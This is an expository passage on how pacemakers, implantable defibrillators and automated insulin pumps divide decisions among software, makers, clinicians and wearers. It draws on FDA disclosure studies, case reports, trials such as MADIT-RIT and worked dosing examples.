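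For the same reason, an explanation of a model's output does not show a wearer who checked it. One well-known explanation method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), published in 2016 by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. As Creel describes it, LIME queries a model from outside and fits a much simpler linear model to its behaviour near the case in question. A doctor who receives the diagnosis "flu" from an opaque system can then see which of the patient's symptoms counted most towards it. These reasons are reconstructed, because the original system weighed hundreds or thousands of small factors and contained no reasons in that form.

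For an ECG patch, such a method might attribute a warning mainly to irregular intervals between heartbeats. This explanation depends only on the recording and the model, so it would be the same whether a cardiologist had confirmed the finding, a technician had clicked past it or nobody had looked. A note that a technician had reviewed the recording would show who checked it but would not explain the result.

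Knowing a device's rule and who sets it does not give the wearer any control. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. Noah's family could know the band's rule, and know that the maker sets it, without having any way to get it changed.

### What makers publish about authorised devices

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, usually with a summary of the evidence behind each decision. Lin and colleagues went through the summaries of all 691 devices on the list that the agency had cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. They recorded whether each summary contained a range of facts about the device's testing and safety. These were among the most frequent omissions:

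| Information | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Demographic characteristics of the people studied | 660 (95.5%) |
| Separate results for groups such as women or older people | 631 (91.3%) |
| Number of study sites | 564 (81.6%) |
| Sensitivity (the share of real cases that the device detects) | 525 (76.0%) |
| Results of a safety assessment | 496 (71.8%) |
| Sample size | 368 (53.3%) |
| Study design | 323 (46.7%) |

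Lin and colleagues did not combine the items into a score, so there is no average score for these devices. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, an older survey of 14 healthcare AI products, did score transparency, and the products received between 6.4% and 60.9% of the maximum. All 14 came with a description of their inputs and outputs, but only seven had a summary of the method.

Lin and colleagues found that the share of summaries with results for separate groups rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards, while the share with safety results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Even a summary that counts as reporting safety may contain little information about it. The summary for the BodyGuardian remote monitoring system lists electrical safety, software, skin-contact materials and usability among the things tested, but the extract that Lin and colleagues reproduce gives no results.

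Loganathan and colleagues examined what the public documents for 1,016 devices disclose about the AI itself. For 55.8% of the devices, the documents mentioned machine learning, deep learning or a convolutional neural network (a type often used for images). For another 28.6% they used only basic AI terms, and for 15.6% they gave no detail about the AI. A mention of one of the more specific terms was enough to place a device in the first group, but a doctor cannot tell from the words "machine learning" what data the maker used or whether the model still changes after sale.

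Independent evidence is scarce too. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for trials and publications on every AI device cleared up to 5 December 2025. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*, they could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three studies, or 0.2%, measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

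Most devices in these counts are not wearables. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* lists 1,059 radiology devices, of which three had registered prospective trials. This leaves about 31 with trials among the other 298, or roughly one in ten, so the overall figure probably understates the evidence for heart monitors and similar devices.

The FDA sorts the listed devices by medical specialty, so it is unclear how many are wearable. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations in 17 specialty panels up to the end of 2025. A device's panel does not necessarily indicate where people use it. Cardiovascular devices made up about a tenth of the devices in each of Lin's and Loganathan's samples, but that category can include hospital software as well as patches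 and watches.

A wearer or doctor who relies on a public summary cannot see what it omits, though the FDA may still have the information, because the maker may have submitted it confidentially. The items that Lin, Loganathan and their colleagues extracted cover the model and its testing, but not whether a technician reviews the output or who receives an alert. A device could therefore do well on every item and still leave its wearer waiting for a call.

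### Does proven reliability make explanation unnecessary?

Some philosophers think that the demand to understand medical AI is misplaced. In 2019 Alex John London made the case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, and Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a related one two years later in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* The core of the argument runs as follows:

1. Doctors have long used treatments that nobody fully understood. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.
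2. What justifies using such treatments is evidence that they work. Plausible theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong or incomplete.
3. Researchers can test an opaque model in the same way, by comparing its results with the truth in the kind of patients for whom it is meant.
4. Insisting on a model that people can understand may mean accepting a less accurate one.
5. When deciding whether to rely on a model, doctors should therefore care more about its proven reliability than about an explanation of its results.

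Durán and Jongsma add a theory they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing a result if the method that produced it gives correct results most of the time. Signs of such reliability include formal checks of the software, stable results when conditions vary slightly, a good track record and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma also point out that an explanation itself needs justifying. If one program is used to explain another, someone has to show that the explaining program can be trusted.

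Creel accepts that a record of success matters, but argues against giving up on transparency, partly because it helps people find errors. In her best example, cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, found that the results differed and uncovered coding errors unknown to their field. Both packages were widely used, so a good reputation had not been enough to rule out errors. But the case also gives some support to those who would do without transparency, because the scientists discovered the problem by comparing outputs, which requires no look inside. Access to the code then allowed them to locate it.

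The comparison with aspirin is weaker for devices that change. A tablet bought in June contains the same drug as one bought in March, whereas a software update or a self-adjusting threshold can turn a tested wristband into an untested one. A test in adults would also prove little about Noah. London anticipates part of this objection, since he wants doctors to use a model only for validated purposes.

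If three quarters of the FDA summaries omit the device's sensitivity, most wearers and doctors cannot judge its reliability from those summaries any better than they can judge its inner workings. The argument, if sound, is therefore a reason to require makers to publish much more evidence than they do now.

Finally, reliability cannot do everything an explanation can. Noah's family want to know which situations upset him, and a band that was always right but gave no context would not help them find out. Durán and Jongsma conclude only that a reliable result gives a doctor good reason to believe it. She still has to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient.

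The argument could in principle also apply when the allocation of tasks is opaque. Researchers would have to test the whole arrangement, including the service and the clinic, by measuring how often a wearer with a dangerous heart rhythm gets help in time. If a patch's software detects 98 of 100 such episodes but people act promptly on only 70% of the alerts, help arrives in time in about 69 episodes. Perfect software would raise this only to 70. The published accuracy of 98% would be correct, but it would be a poor measure of how safe the wearers are.

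The allocation of tasks would matter to the wearer even if the whole arrangement worked well, because he is part of it. Patients took aspirin safely without knowing its mechanism, but they had to know how many tablets to take and when to see a doctor. Similarly, someone with an ECG patch can manage without understanding the network that analyses his heartbeat, but he has to know whether to call an ambulance himself.

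## Pacemakers and defibrillators: fixed rules that act without asking

A pacemaker senses, decides and acts without anyone's approval, so its wearer has almost nothing to do. Makers publish many of its rules in manuals for clinicians, but its behavior is still hard to follow, because a few simple rules can combine in ways that surprise even cardiologists, and because someone usually chose the settings long before they matter. The same is true of implantable defibrillators, which can give an electric shock when the heart races dangerously.

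### How a pacemaker decides to pace

In a healthy heart, a group of cells called the sinus node starts each beat. Its signal makes the upper chambers (the atria) contract, and after a short pause it reaches the lower chambers (the ventricles), which pump blood to the body. Pacemakers treat hearts in which the signal comes too slowly or does not reach the ventricles. The second condition is called atrioventricular (AV) block.

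Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007) sets out the basic rules. The company released it to teach engineers, not to describe a product. A three- or four-letter code gives the mode. In DDD mode, the device senses and paces both the atria and the ventricles, and makes the ventricles follow the atria. In VVI mode, it senses and paces only the ventricles, and sends no pulse if they beat on their own. An added R means the rate also responds to exertion.

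Suppose a clinician has chosen DDD mode, a lower rate limit of 60 beats a minute (one beat every 1,000 milliseconds) and an AV delay of 150 milliseconds. Each cycle then runs as follows:

1. After a ventricular beat, the device waits up to 850 milliseconds for the atria to beat. If they do not, it paces them.
2. An atrial beat, natural or paced, starts the AV delay. If the ventricles have not beaten by the end of it, the device paces them.
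3. After the ventricular beat, the device ignores atrial signals for a set time, the post-ventricular atrial refractory period (PVARP). Without this pause, it could count an electrical echo of the ventricular beat as a new atrial beat.

A signal counts as a beat only if it exceeds a sensitivity threshold, which the clinician also sets. An upper rate limit restricts how fast the device may pace the ventricles when it follows the atria.

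If a wearer's sinus node does not speed up during exertion, the device can raise the heart rate when an accelerometer detects movement. The clinician sets how much movement triggers the increase, how strongly and quickly the rate responds, and a separate maximum rate. Movement only approximates the body's need for blood. The review *Exercise Stress Testing in Clinical Cardiology* warns that standard settings do not adequately reproduce the behaviour of a healthy sinus node, and recommends adjusting them during an exercise test.

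Following the atria becomes harmful when they beat too fast, as in atrial fibrillation, because the device would keep pacing the ventricles too fast. Mode switching prevents this. If the atrial rate stays above the upper limit for long enough, the device stops following the atria, switches to VVIR mode and gradually lowers the pacing rate. It switches back when the fast atrial rhythm ends.

Fixed rules can also change a device's settings. Boston Scientific's *Reference Guide* for several of its pacemaker families describes a function that tests the atrial threshold, the lowest voltage that makes the atria beat, every 21 hours. The device lowers the voltage in steps until its pulses no longer produce a beat. It then sets the output to twice the highest threshold from the last seven successful tests, but never below 2 volts or above 5. The output therefore rises immediately after one high result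 but does not fall after one low result. The pacemaker adjusts itself to its wearer, as Noah's wristband might, but a clinician can look up the rule it follows.

### Why the pulse can halve during exercise

The AV delay and the PVARP together determine how fast an atrial rhythm the device can follow. *Advanced Timing Cycles*, a set of teaching slides, gives the formulas:

total atrial refractory period = AV delay + PVARP

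highest atrial rate the device can follow beat for beat = 60,000 / total atrial refractory period (milliseconds)

An AV delay of 150 milliseconds and a PVARP of 250 add up to 400 milliseconds, so the highest rate is 150 beats a minute unless the clinician has capped it lower. If the wearer runs upstairs and the atria reach 152 beats a minute, they beat every 395 milliseconds. The device paces the ventricles 150 milliseconds after one atrial beat, so the next atrial beat comes 245 milliseconds after that pulse. The PVARP still has 5 milliseconds to run, so the device ignores this beat and responds to the one after it. The ventricles now beat every 790 milliseconds, or 76 times a minute, although the wearer needs more blood during exercise.

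Cardiologists call this 2:1 block. The device's settings determine the heart rate at which it begins. Biotronik's *Pacemaker Timing Cycles* (2024) uses an AV delay of 200 milliseconds and a PVARP of 400 as its example, which puts the limit at 100 beats a minute. With those settings, a wearer's heart rate could drop to about 50 on a brisk walk.

A lower upper limit makes the change less abrupt. Suppose the clinician sets it to 120 beats a minute, so the device must wait at least 500 milliseconds after a ventricular beat before it paces the ventricles. If the atria beat every 460 milliseconds (about 130 a minute), the device delays each pulse a little more than the last. The AV delay grows from 150 to 190 and then 230 milliseconds. The next atrial beat falls within the PVARP, and the device skips it. The ventricles therefore follow three atrial beats out of four, an average of about 98 a minute.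 This pattern is called Wenckebach behaviour. The patient's pulse still halves if the atrial rate goes above 150.

Clinicians read and change the implant's settings with a computer called a programmer. Boston Scientific's programmer rejects a total refractory period longer than the interval between beats at the upper rate limit, but accepts one equal to it. With that setting, the pulse can halve as soon as the atria beat faster than the limit.

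### Marie Moe's staircase

The security researcher Marie Moe described what this feels like at a hacker conference in Hamburg (Moe and Leverett, *Unpatchable*, 2015). She had received a pacemaker for AV block four years earlier. Two or three weeks after the operation, she was climbing the long staircase at Covent Garden station in London when she suddenly ran out of breath and felt that she was going to die. Her pulse had dropped from 160 to 80 beats per minute in a second or less. According to Moe, the pacemaker's upper limit was at its default of 160, which suited a typical patient aged about 80 but was too low for her.

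The numbers fit the formula. A limit of 160 beats per minute corresponds to 375 milliseconds between beats, and a device with a total refractory period of exactly that length would go straight from 160 to 80. With a shorter refractory period, Moe would have lost only occasional beats at first. She did not give her AV delay or PVARP, so we can't check which applied. She called the halving a safety mechanism, but in the standard design it is a side effect of one. The PVARP protects against false signals, but it also makes the device ignore real atrial beats that fall within it.

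Her clinicians took two or three months to find the cause because they believed they had already corrected the limit. A software bug made the programming device display settings that differed from the pacemaker's actual ones. The clinicians discovered this only when they monitored her heart while she rode an exercise bike. The rule was simple and the clinicians were responsible for the setting, but they could not see its true value.

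The account is Moe's own. The Parallax's *Living on the edge of heartbreak*, an interview from the same week, confirms her training in cryptography and network security but does not cover the staircase incident. She declined to name the pacemaker's manufacturer, so outsiders cannot compare her account with the company's records.

### Normal behaviour that looks like a fault

Medical case reports document similar events much better. Gupta, Cole and colleagues (2025) report in *'Hitting a brick wall'* on a 59-year-old man with complete AV block and heart failure who became breathless at a predictable point on the treadmill. The first tests suggested that his heart disease was getting worse. His pacemaker had recorded no alerts or mode switches. The team then monitored his ECG, breathing and pacemaker while he exercised. Above its upper limit of 140 beats a minute, the pacemaker began to skip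 beats. His pulse soon fell to about 75 and his oxygen uptake dropped.

The clinicians raised the limit to 170, and his symptoms resolved. They also started two heart failure drugs and did not repeat the exercise test, so the new setting may not be the only reason his heart's pumping later improved. The recording during exercise is still strong evidence that the pacemaker caused the sudden drop.

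An optional function can cause the same problem well below the programmed limit. Pacing the ventricles for years can weaken the heart, so some devices periodically lengthen the AV delay to check whether the heart's own signal will get through. *Exercise-induced atrioventricular block in a patient with a pacemaker* (Nuevo-Gallardo, Rojo-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 65-year-old woman whose pulse fell as she exercised harder. Boston Scientific's version of this function, AV Search+, had lengthened the delay so much that every second atrial beat fell within the PVARP. Her symptoms disappeared after the clinicians switched AV Search+ off.

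In the worked example above, lengthening the AV delay from 150 to 300 milliseconds would reduce the highest rate the device can follow from 150 to 109 beats per minute. The programmer would give no warning because it leaves out the AV Search+ delay when it calculates the total refractory period, as Boston Scientific notes. A clinician could enter settings that pass the check and still halve the wearer's pulse during moderate exercise.

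Other cases looked like technical failures:

- *Inappropriate Ventricular Pacing With Exercise in an 11‐Year‐Old Girl* concerns a device that was supposed to pace only if the girl's heart fell below 40 beats a minute, but did so when it exceeded about 180. It seemed to be missing her heartbeats. In fact, it was ignoring any beat that came within 330 milliseconds of the previous one, as its default refractory period required. Shortening the period to 270 milliseconds solved the problem.
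- *"Unreasonable" ventricular pacings* analyses an ECG that suggested that a pacemaker was failing to detect atrial beats. One of the puzzling spikes turned out to be a backup pulse. The device had sent it because its automatic check wrongly indicated that the previous pulse had failed to make the heart beat.
- In *Rapid atrial pacing above the maximum sensor rate*, a pacemaker with limits of 105 for following the atria and 130 for responding to movement paced a man's atria at 180 to 190 beats a minute after a mode switch. The explanation again lay in the way the device's timing intervals set its rate.

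Doctors publish such cases because they are instructive, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. However, the review *Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing in Patients with Cardiac Pacemakers* describes the upper rate limit as the setting most likely to be inappropriate when a patient starts rehabilitation, because it reflects how active the patient was just after the operation. The wearer notices the breathlessness, but only a clinician with a device programmer, and often a treadmill, can trace it to a setting.

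### How a defibrillator decides to treat

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) treats dangerously fast rhythms that arise in the ventricles. In ventricular tachycardia, they beat too fast to fill properly. In ventricular fibrillation, they quiver and pump hardly any blood, and the person soon loses consciousness. The device has to act quickly, but it also has to avoid shocking someone whose heart is racing for a harmless reason. It typically works through these steps:

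1. It measures the time between ventricular beats and assigns the rhythm to a rate zone, such as 170 to 199 beats a minute.
2. It waits until the fast rhythm has lasted for a set number of beats or seconds.
3. In the slower zones, programs called discriminators check whether the rhythm comes from the atria, which would usually make a shock inappropriate. One compares the timing of atrial and ventricular beats, and another compares the shape of each beat with a stored normal one.
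4. If the rhythm still counts as dangerous, the device may first try antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of rapid pulses that can interrupt a tachycardia without a shock.
5. If that fails, or if the rhythm is fast enough to be fibrillation, it charges and gives a shock.

Discriminators can be wrong at the same time. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* shows a recording from a wearer whose treatment zone began at an interval of 370 milliseconds, about 162 beats a minute, because of an earlier ventricular tachycardia at that rate. This time the fast rhythm was caused by atrial fibrillation. The timing program classified the atria and ventricles as beating independently, which suggests a ventricular rhythm, probably because the relation between them kept changing. The shape program found an average match of less than 70% over eight beats.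 Both results favored treatment, and the device gave an unnecessary shock.

### Settings that decide in advance

For years, clinicians set defibrillators to treat early and accepted some unnecessary shocks, because they thought any delay would let a tachycardia become fatal. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, in which atrial fibrillation and other rhythms from above the ventricles accounted for more than 80% of inappropriate shocks. Patients who received such shocks had twice the risk of death. The shocks may not have caused the additional deaths, because people with sicker hearts are also more likely to develop atrial fibrillation.

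MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial published in 2012, compared defibrillator settings in three groups totalling 1,500 patients. In the high-rate group, the device treated only rhythms of at least 200 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds. In the delayed group, it waited 60 seconds before treating rhythms of 170 to 199 beats a minute and 12 seconds before treating those of 200 to 249. The third group had conventional settings.

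Suppose a wearer's heart races at 185 beats a minute for 20 seconds and then calms down by itself. A device set to treat rates from 170 after a delay of a few seconds would treat this episode, but one with either the high-rate or the delayed settings would not. The settings a clinician entered months earlier determine whether the device treats the same episode.

*Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* summarises the results of this and similar trials. Higher rate limits and longer delays significantly reduced inappropriate therapy. Patients with higher limits did not faint significantly more often, and their risk of death was lower. The trials assigned settings at random, so they provide much better evidence that these settings affect survival than the MADIT II analysis does.

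The approach MADIT-RIT supported is now ordinary practice. In 2019, *Optimal Strategies* recommended its settings, or those of another trial, ADVANCE III. *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* (2026) treats high rate limits and long detection times as contemporary programming. Some clinicians have set even higher limits. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. Inappropriate therapy occurred in 2% of patients a year, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. But all these patients had received the device as a precaution, so the result does not apply to someone who has already had a slower but dangerous tachycardia.

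A new recommendation also doesn't change an implanted defibrillator's decisions unless a clinician reprograms the device. *Outcomes Following Standardized Reprogramming* points out that far more people have a defibrillator programmed before the trials than receive a new one in any given year.

### Where learned models come in

None of the rules described so far requires a trained network. Learned models are used in the software that sorts recordings after an implant has sent them to its maker. For example, Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI runs on the company's servers and filters out false alarms from an implanted monitor that records the heart rhythm but does not treat it.

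Such a filter takes over the first review of each recording, though it doesn't treat the heart. A nurse who used to dismiss false alarms can now spend her time on the real ones, but she may not notice when the software wrongly dismisses a recording unless the clinic checks a sample of what it filters out. She also has less control over the rule, because she can read and change a defibrillator's rate limit on the programmer but can't read or change the network on the maker's server.

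### Is the defibrillator a model of supervised autonomy?

Some doctors see the defibrillator as a precedent for medical AI that acts by itself. Modi (2026), in *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, argues that clinicians accepted it despite its imperfect detection because its autonomy had explicit limits. Clinicians can program its detection zones and override it, its therapies come in tiers, and anyone with a device programmer can read its record afterwards. Modi adds that makers, clinicians and health systems each had clear responsibilities.

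The first two points are convincing. A clinician can understand the rule "treat above 200 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds", use it to predict what the device will do, and change it. Few learned models offer anything comparable, and Modi himself says that partly opaque systems will need continuous monitoring.

Clinicians have little chance to override a defibrillator, because it may treat within seconds, usually with no clinician present. In practice, they supervise it by choosing the settings beforehand and reading the record later. That record can be wrong or incomplete. Moe's clinicians read a false setting from their screen, and the pacemaker in Leeds had stored no alert about the beats it was skipping. Both cases involved pacemakers, but defibrillator checks rely on the same kind of programmer and stored data.

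The history of defibrillator settings is a more serious problem for Modi's argument. Clinicians set the devices to treat too early even though they could already program and interrogate them. They could see the unnecessary shocks in the records, but it took randomised trials to establish that waiting longer was safe. Modi acknowledges that many clinical AI systems reach patients without such trials and proposes monitoring them after introduction, but this history suggests that monitoring may not be enough.

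Modi does not include the wearer among the responsible parties. Moe learned from a technical manual that her pacemaker had a second wireless connection, through which a bedside unit could send its data to the maker's server for her doctor to read. Nobody had told her about this connection. It was switched off, but she had no access to the data the pacemaker collected. Moe and Leverett also mention Hugo Campos, who has a defibrillator and campaigned for access to his own data. He was among the patients behind a 2015 exemption from US copyright law that allows researchers to reverse-engineer medical devices. The exemption does not oblige makers to give wearers their data, though access may have improved since then.

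Seeing the data would still not give the wearer a say in the treatment. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes having the wearer confirm through a phone app whether therapy is needed. The aim is to further reduce inappropriate shocks, which modern settings have already cut to 7% of patients over four years. The wearer can report being awake and feeling well, which heart rate does not reveal. But someone who has fainted can't answer, so the device would need a rule for how long to wait, which a clinician or the maker would have to set in advance.

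## Automated insulin delivery: a task shared minute by minute

Unlike a defibrillator, which may go for years without treating its wearer, an automated insulin system adjusts the dose every few minutes, and the wearer still has to help several times a day. People use it mainly for type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Without insulin, sugar (glucose) from food builds up in the blood instead of entering the body's cells. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person may pass out.

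An insulin pump delivers a small background dose day and night, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, to cover meals or bring down high glucose. With a conventional pump, the basal rates follow a preset programme and the wearer decides on every bolus. Automated systems adjust the basal dose themselves, and some also give boluses. Most are hybrid closed loops, meaning the wearer still has to enter meals.

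### Sensor, algorithm and pump

A sensor on the skin measures glucose in the fluid beneath it, usually every five minutes, and sends the reading to the pump or a phone. An algorithm on that device calculates the dose, and the pump delivers it under the skin. Choosing the dose is difficult because glucose in the tissue fluid lags several minutes behind glucose in the blood, injected insulin works for hours, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered. An algorithm that responded only to the latest reading would add more insulin before the earlier doses had worked.

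Most systems use one of two kinds of controller, the part of the software that sets the dose. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller works with the error, e, which is the measured glucose minus the target:

insulin rate = basal rate + Kp × e + Ki × (total of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The proportional term adds more insulin the further glucose is above the target. The integral term keeps growing while glucose stays high, so it can make up for a basal rate that is always a little too low. The derivative term adds insulin when glucose is rising and subtracts it when glucose is falling. The constants Kp, Ki and Kd set the strength of each response.

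Suppose a wearer's glucose is 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) and falling by 1.5 mg/dl a minute, and her target is 120 mg/dl. With invented values of 0.01 for Kp and 0.4 for Kd, the proportional term adds 0.6 units of insulin an hour and the derivative term subtracts 0.6. If the integral term is near zero, the pump gives no extra insulin although her glucose is well above the target. She might think the pump had failed, when it gave no extra insulin because her glucose was already falling.

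A model predictive controller (MPC) contains a model of how insulin and food change a person's glucose. It predicts the effect of many possible series of future doses and selects the series with the lowest cost:

cost = sum of (predicted glucose − target)² + λ × sum of (dose − basal dose)²

The glucose sum covers the next few minutes or hours. Because departures from the target are squared, one large departure adds a greater penalty than several small ones. The dose sum penalizes unusual doses, and the weight λ determines how cautious the controller is. Fixed limits rule out doses that are too large. The pump delivers only the first dose in the series, and the calculation starts again when a new reading arrives five minutes later.

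Some controllers aim for a zone instead of a single target. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a research system with a zone of 90 to 120 mg/dl by day and 100 to 120 by night. It penalises only predicted glucose above the zone, so a prediction of 115 is not penalised and a prediction of 130 is treated as 10 mg/dl too high.

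Neither kind of controller needs a trained network, and any control engineer can explain the formulas. But a wearer usually cannot find out the values used in them, such as λ, or the details of the prediction model.

### One correction dose in numbers

Suppose the software predicts that a wearer's glucose will reach 210 mg/dl. The target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dl, a figure known as her correction factor. She also has 1.2 units from earlier doses still active in her body (insulin on board). The full correction is:

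(210 − 110) / 50 − 1.2 = 0.8 units

A system that delivers 60% of this gives 0.48 units, or about 0.5.

Control-IQ, the software in pumps from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, follows a rule of this kind. According to the company's quick reference guide, when the software predicts glucose above 180 mg/dl, it calculates a correction bolus with a target of 110 mg/dl and delivers 60% of that dose. It gives no automatic bolus within 60 minutes of another bolus, even one the wearer cancelled. Tandem's *Correction Factor*, a page for clinicians from September 2026, gives the same threshold, target and percentage for the current version, Control-IQ+. This version predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem's *Control-IQ+ Technology* (2026).

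Cambridge University Hospitals also tell patients that the calculation accounts for insulin on board. Bolus calculators normally subtract the active insulin first, which gives the 0.48 units above. If the software instead took 60% of the two units first and then subtracted the 1.2 active units, the wearer would get nothing. A wearer could easily miss the order of these steps in a one-sentence description of the rule.

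| Number in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Predicted glucose (210) | Software, from the sensor readings |
| Threshold for an automatic bolus (180) | Maker |
| Target (110) | Maker |
| Correction factor (50) | Clinician and wearer, in the pump's settings |
| Insulin on board (1.2) | Software, from past doses and an assumed duration of action |
| Share delivered (60%) | Maker |
| Minimum gap after another bolus (60 minutes) | Maker |

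A clinic guide to the original Control-IQ, on Manuals.Online, lists the target of 110 and the five-hour duration of insulin action as fixed. The correction factor is therefore the clinician's main way of influencing this dose. Clinicians estimate it by dividing a constant by the number of units of insulin the person uses in a day. For someone who uses 30 units, a constant of 1,800 gives a factor of 60, and 1,500 gives 50. Changing the factor from 60 to 50 would raise the automatic dose in the example from about 0.3 to 0.5 units.

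Tandem Diabetes Care's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026) uses a constant below 1,600 for the correction factor. The company's page on the correction factor links values below 1,580 with more time in the target range and no more time below it. This association does not prove that the lower values caused the improvement. For patients who struggle to give boluses at mealtimes, the page suggests going below 1,500. A clinician who follows this advice moves part of the meal dose from the wearer to the software by changing one number. The wearer's instructions stay the same, and she should still enter her meals, because the software gives an automatic correction only when it predicts high glucose.

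### What five current systems leave to the wearer

The table draws on a July 2026 comparison of five systems by the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists, a US professional body (ADCES, 2026).

| System | What the wearer does at meals | What the software doses by itself | Settings that change the automatic doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Enters grams of carbohydrate; cannot override the suggested dose | Basal insulin; corrections up to every five minutes | Target; assumed duration of insulin action |
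| t:slim X2 and Mobi (Control-IQ) | Enters grams of carbohydrate; may also give corrections | Basal insulin; at most one correction an hour | Basal rates; correction factor |
| Omnipod 5 | Enters grams of carbohydrate; may also give corrections | Basal insulin | Target |
| twiist | Enters grams of carbohydrate; may also give corrections | Basal insulin | Basal rates; maximum basal rate; target range |
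| iLet | Announces a meal as usual, larger or smaller | Basal insulin, corrections and meal doses | Target |

One pump can operate at two different steps of Sheridan's ten-step scale within the same hour. When a Control-IQ wearer enters her lunch, the software suggests a dose and she approves it, which is step 5. If the software gives a correction later in the afternoon, it does so without anyone's approval, which is step 7 or above. During the pump's Sleep Activity, the software gives no automatic corrections, though it can still increase the basal dose. A predicted glucose of 210 may therefore lead to a bolus at 4 p.m. but not at 4 a.m.

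The systems also predict glucose over different periods. Control-IQ bases its adjustments on a prediction for the next 30 minutes, the Omnipod 5 on 60 minutes and the twiist on six hours. A wearer who changes pumps may get different doses for the same readings, even with the same target.

Automation also changes the tasks left to the wearer, as Dekker and Woods would expect. People with diabetes have traditionally treated mild hypoglycaemia with 15 grams of carbohydrate. ADCES now recommends 5 to 10 grams for all five systems, because the algorithm will already have reduced or stopped the insulin. Someone who follows the old rule may end up with high glucose.

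The iLet hides the most from its wearer. She enters her body weight at the start, and the software then calculates her doses and adapts them to her daily patterns. She cannot set basal rates or a correction factor, or give a bolus herself. At meals she enters only whether she is eating her usual amount of carbohydrate, more than usual, or less than usual. The algorithm needs regular behaviour from her while it is learning. ADCES advises wearers to eat mostly their usual meals in the first week and to leave at least four hours between them.

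A wearer whose glucose stays high may be tempted to announce a meal she has not eaten. ADCES warns against this because it disrupts the iLet's adaptation and can cause hypoglycaemia. It gives a similar warning against entering "fake carbs" on the MiniMed 780G. The warnings suggest that some wearers who have no direct way to get more insulin use the meal entry instead, and the software then works as designed but doses for a meal that was not eaten.

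The iLet wearer cannot see how the device's model works, but the division of tasks is quite clear because she announces meals and the device sets every dose. The Control-IQ wearer can see and change more numbers, but she has to remember when the software will correct high glucose and when she must do it herself.

### When a pump stops automating

Early users often had to take the task back. Medtronic launched the MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid closed loop, in the United States in 2017. The device, which used a PID controller, left automatic mode in situations such as when it had delivered its maximum or minimum dose for too long. The wearer then had to prick a finger and enter a blood glucose reading to return to automatic mode. Clinics in California and Colorado that followed early users found that roughly three in ten gave up automatic mode within six months to a year, often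 because of problems with the sensor.

Newer systems handle these interruptions in different ways. The MiniMed 780G first switches to Safe Basal, in which it delivers a basal dose that does not respond to glucose. If the wearer does not enter a blood glucose reading in time, the pump goes to manual mode and stays there until she does. Control-IQ returns to the programmed basal rates after 20 minutes without sensor data and resumes automation by itself when the data return. The twiist also resumes automation by itself.

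After 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5 enters a state called Automated Limited, in which the basal dose no longer responds to glucose. The pump never puts the wearer in manual mode, which saves the wearer work, but the word "automated" makes mode confusion more likely because the most important part of the automation has stopped. Counting exits to manual mode is also a poor way to compare pumps, since an Omnipod 5 could run without sensor data all night and record none. A fair comparison would count the hours in which glucose readings influenced the dose.

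The iLet has no manual mode. If it loses the sensor, it prompts the wearer for blood glucose readings and keeps dosing from them for up to 72 hours. After that, it cannot deliver insulin until the sensor works again. The wearer therefore needs to carry a blood glucose meter and have another way of taking insulin ready, even though the iLet requires the least of her in ordinary use.

### A sensor that reads too low

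A missing signal at least makes the pump change its behaviour, whereas a wrong but plausible one does not. In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could give readings below the true glucose level. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice places the recall in the agency's most serious class. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. An earlier FDA alert listed 736 injuries and seven deaths as of mid-November.

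The fault affected about three million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. About 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths known at that point had occurred in the United States. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Recall Alert* (2026) reports that Abbott traced the cause to one of its several production lines and corrected it.

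The FDA describes harm from people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin because of an incorrect low reading. It does not give a separate figure for pumps that dosed automatically. Such pumps could also have used the incorrect readings, because four of the five systems in the ADCES comparison work with the Libre 3 Plus (all except the MiniMed 780G).

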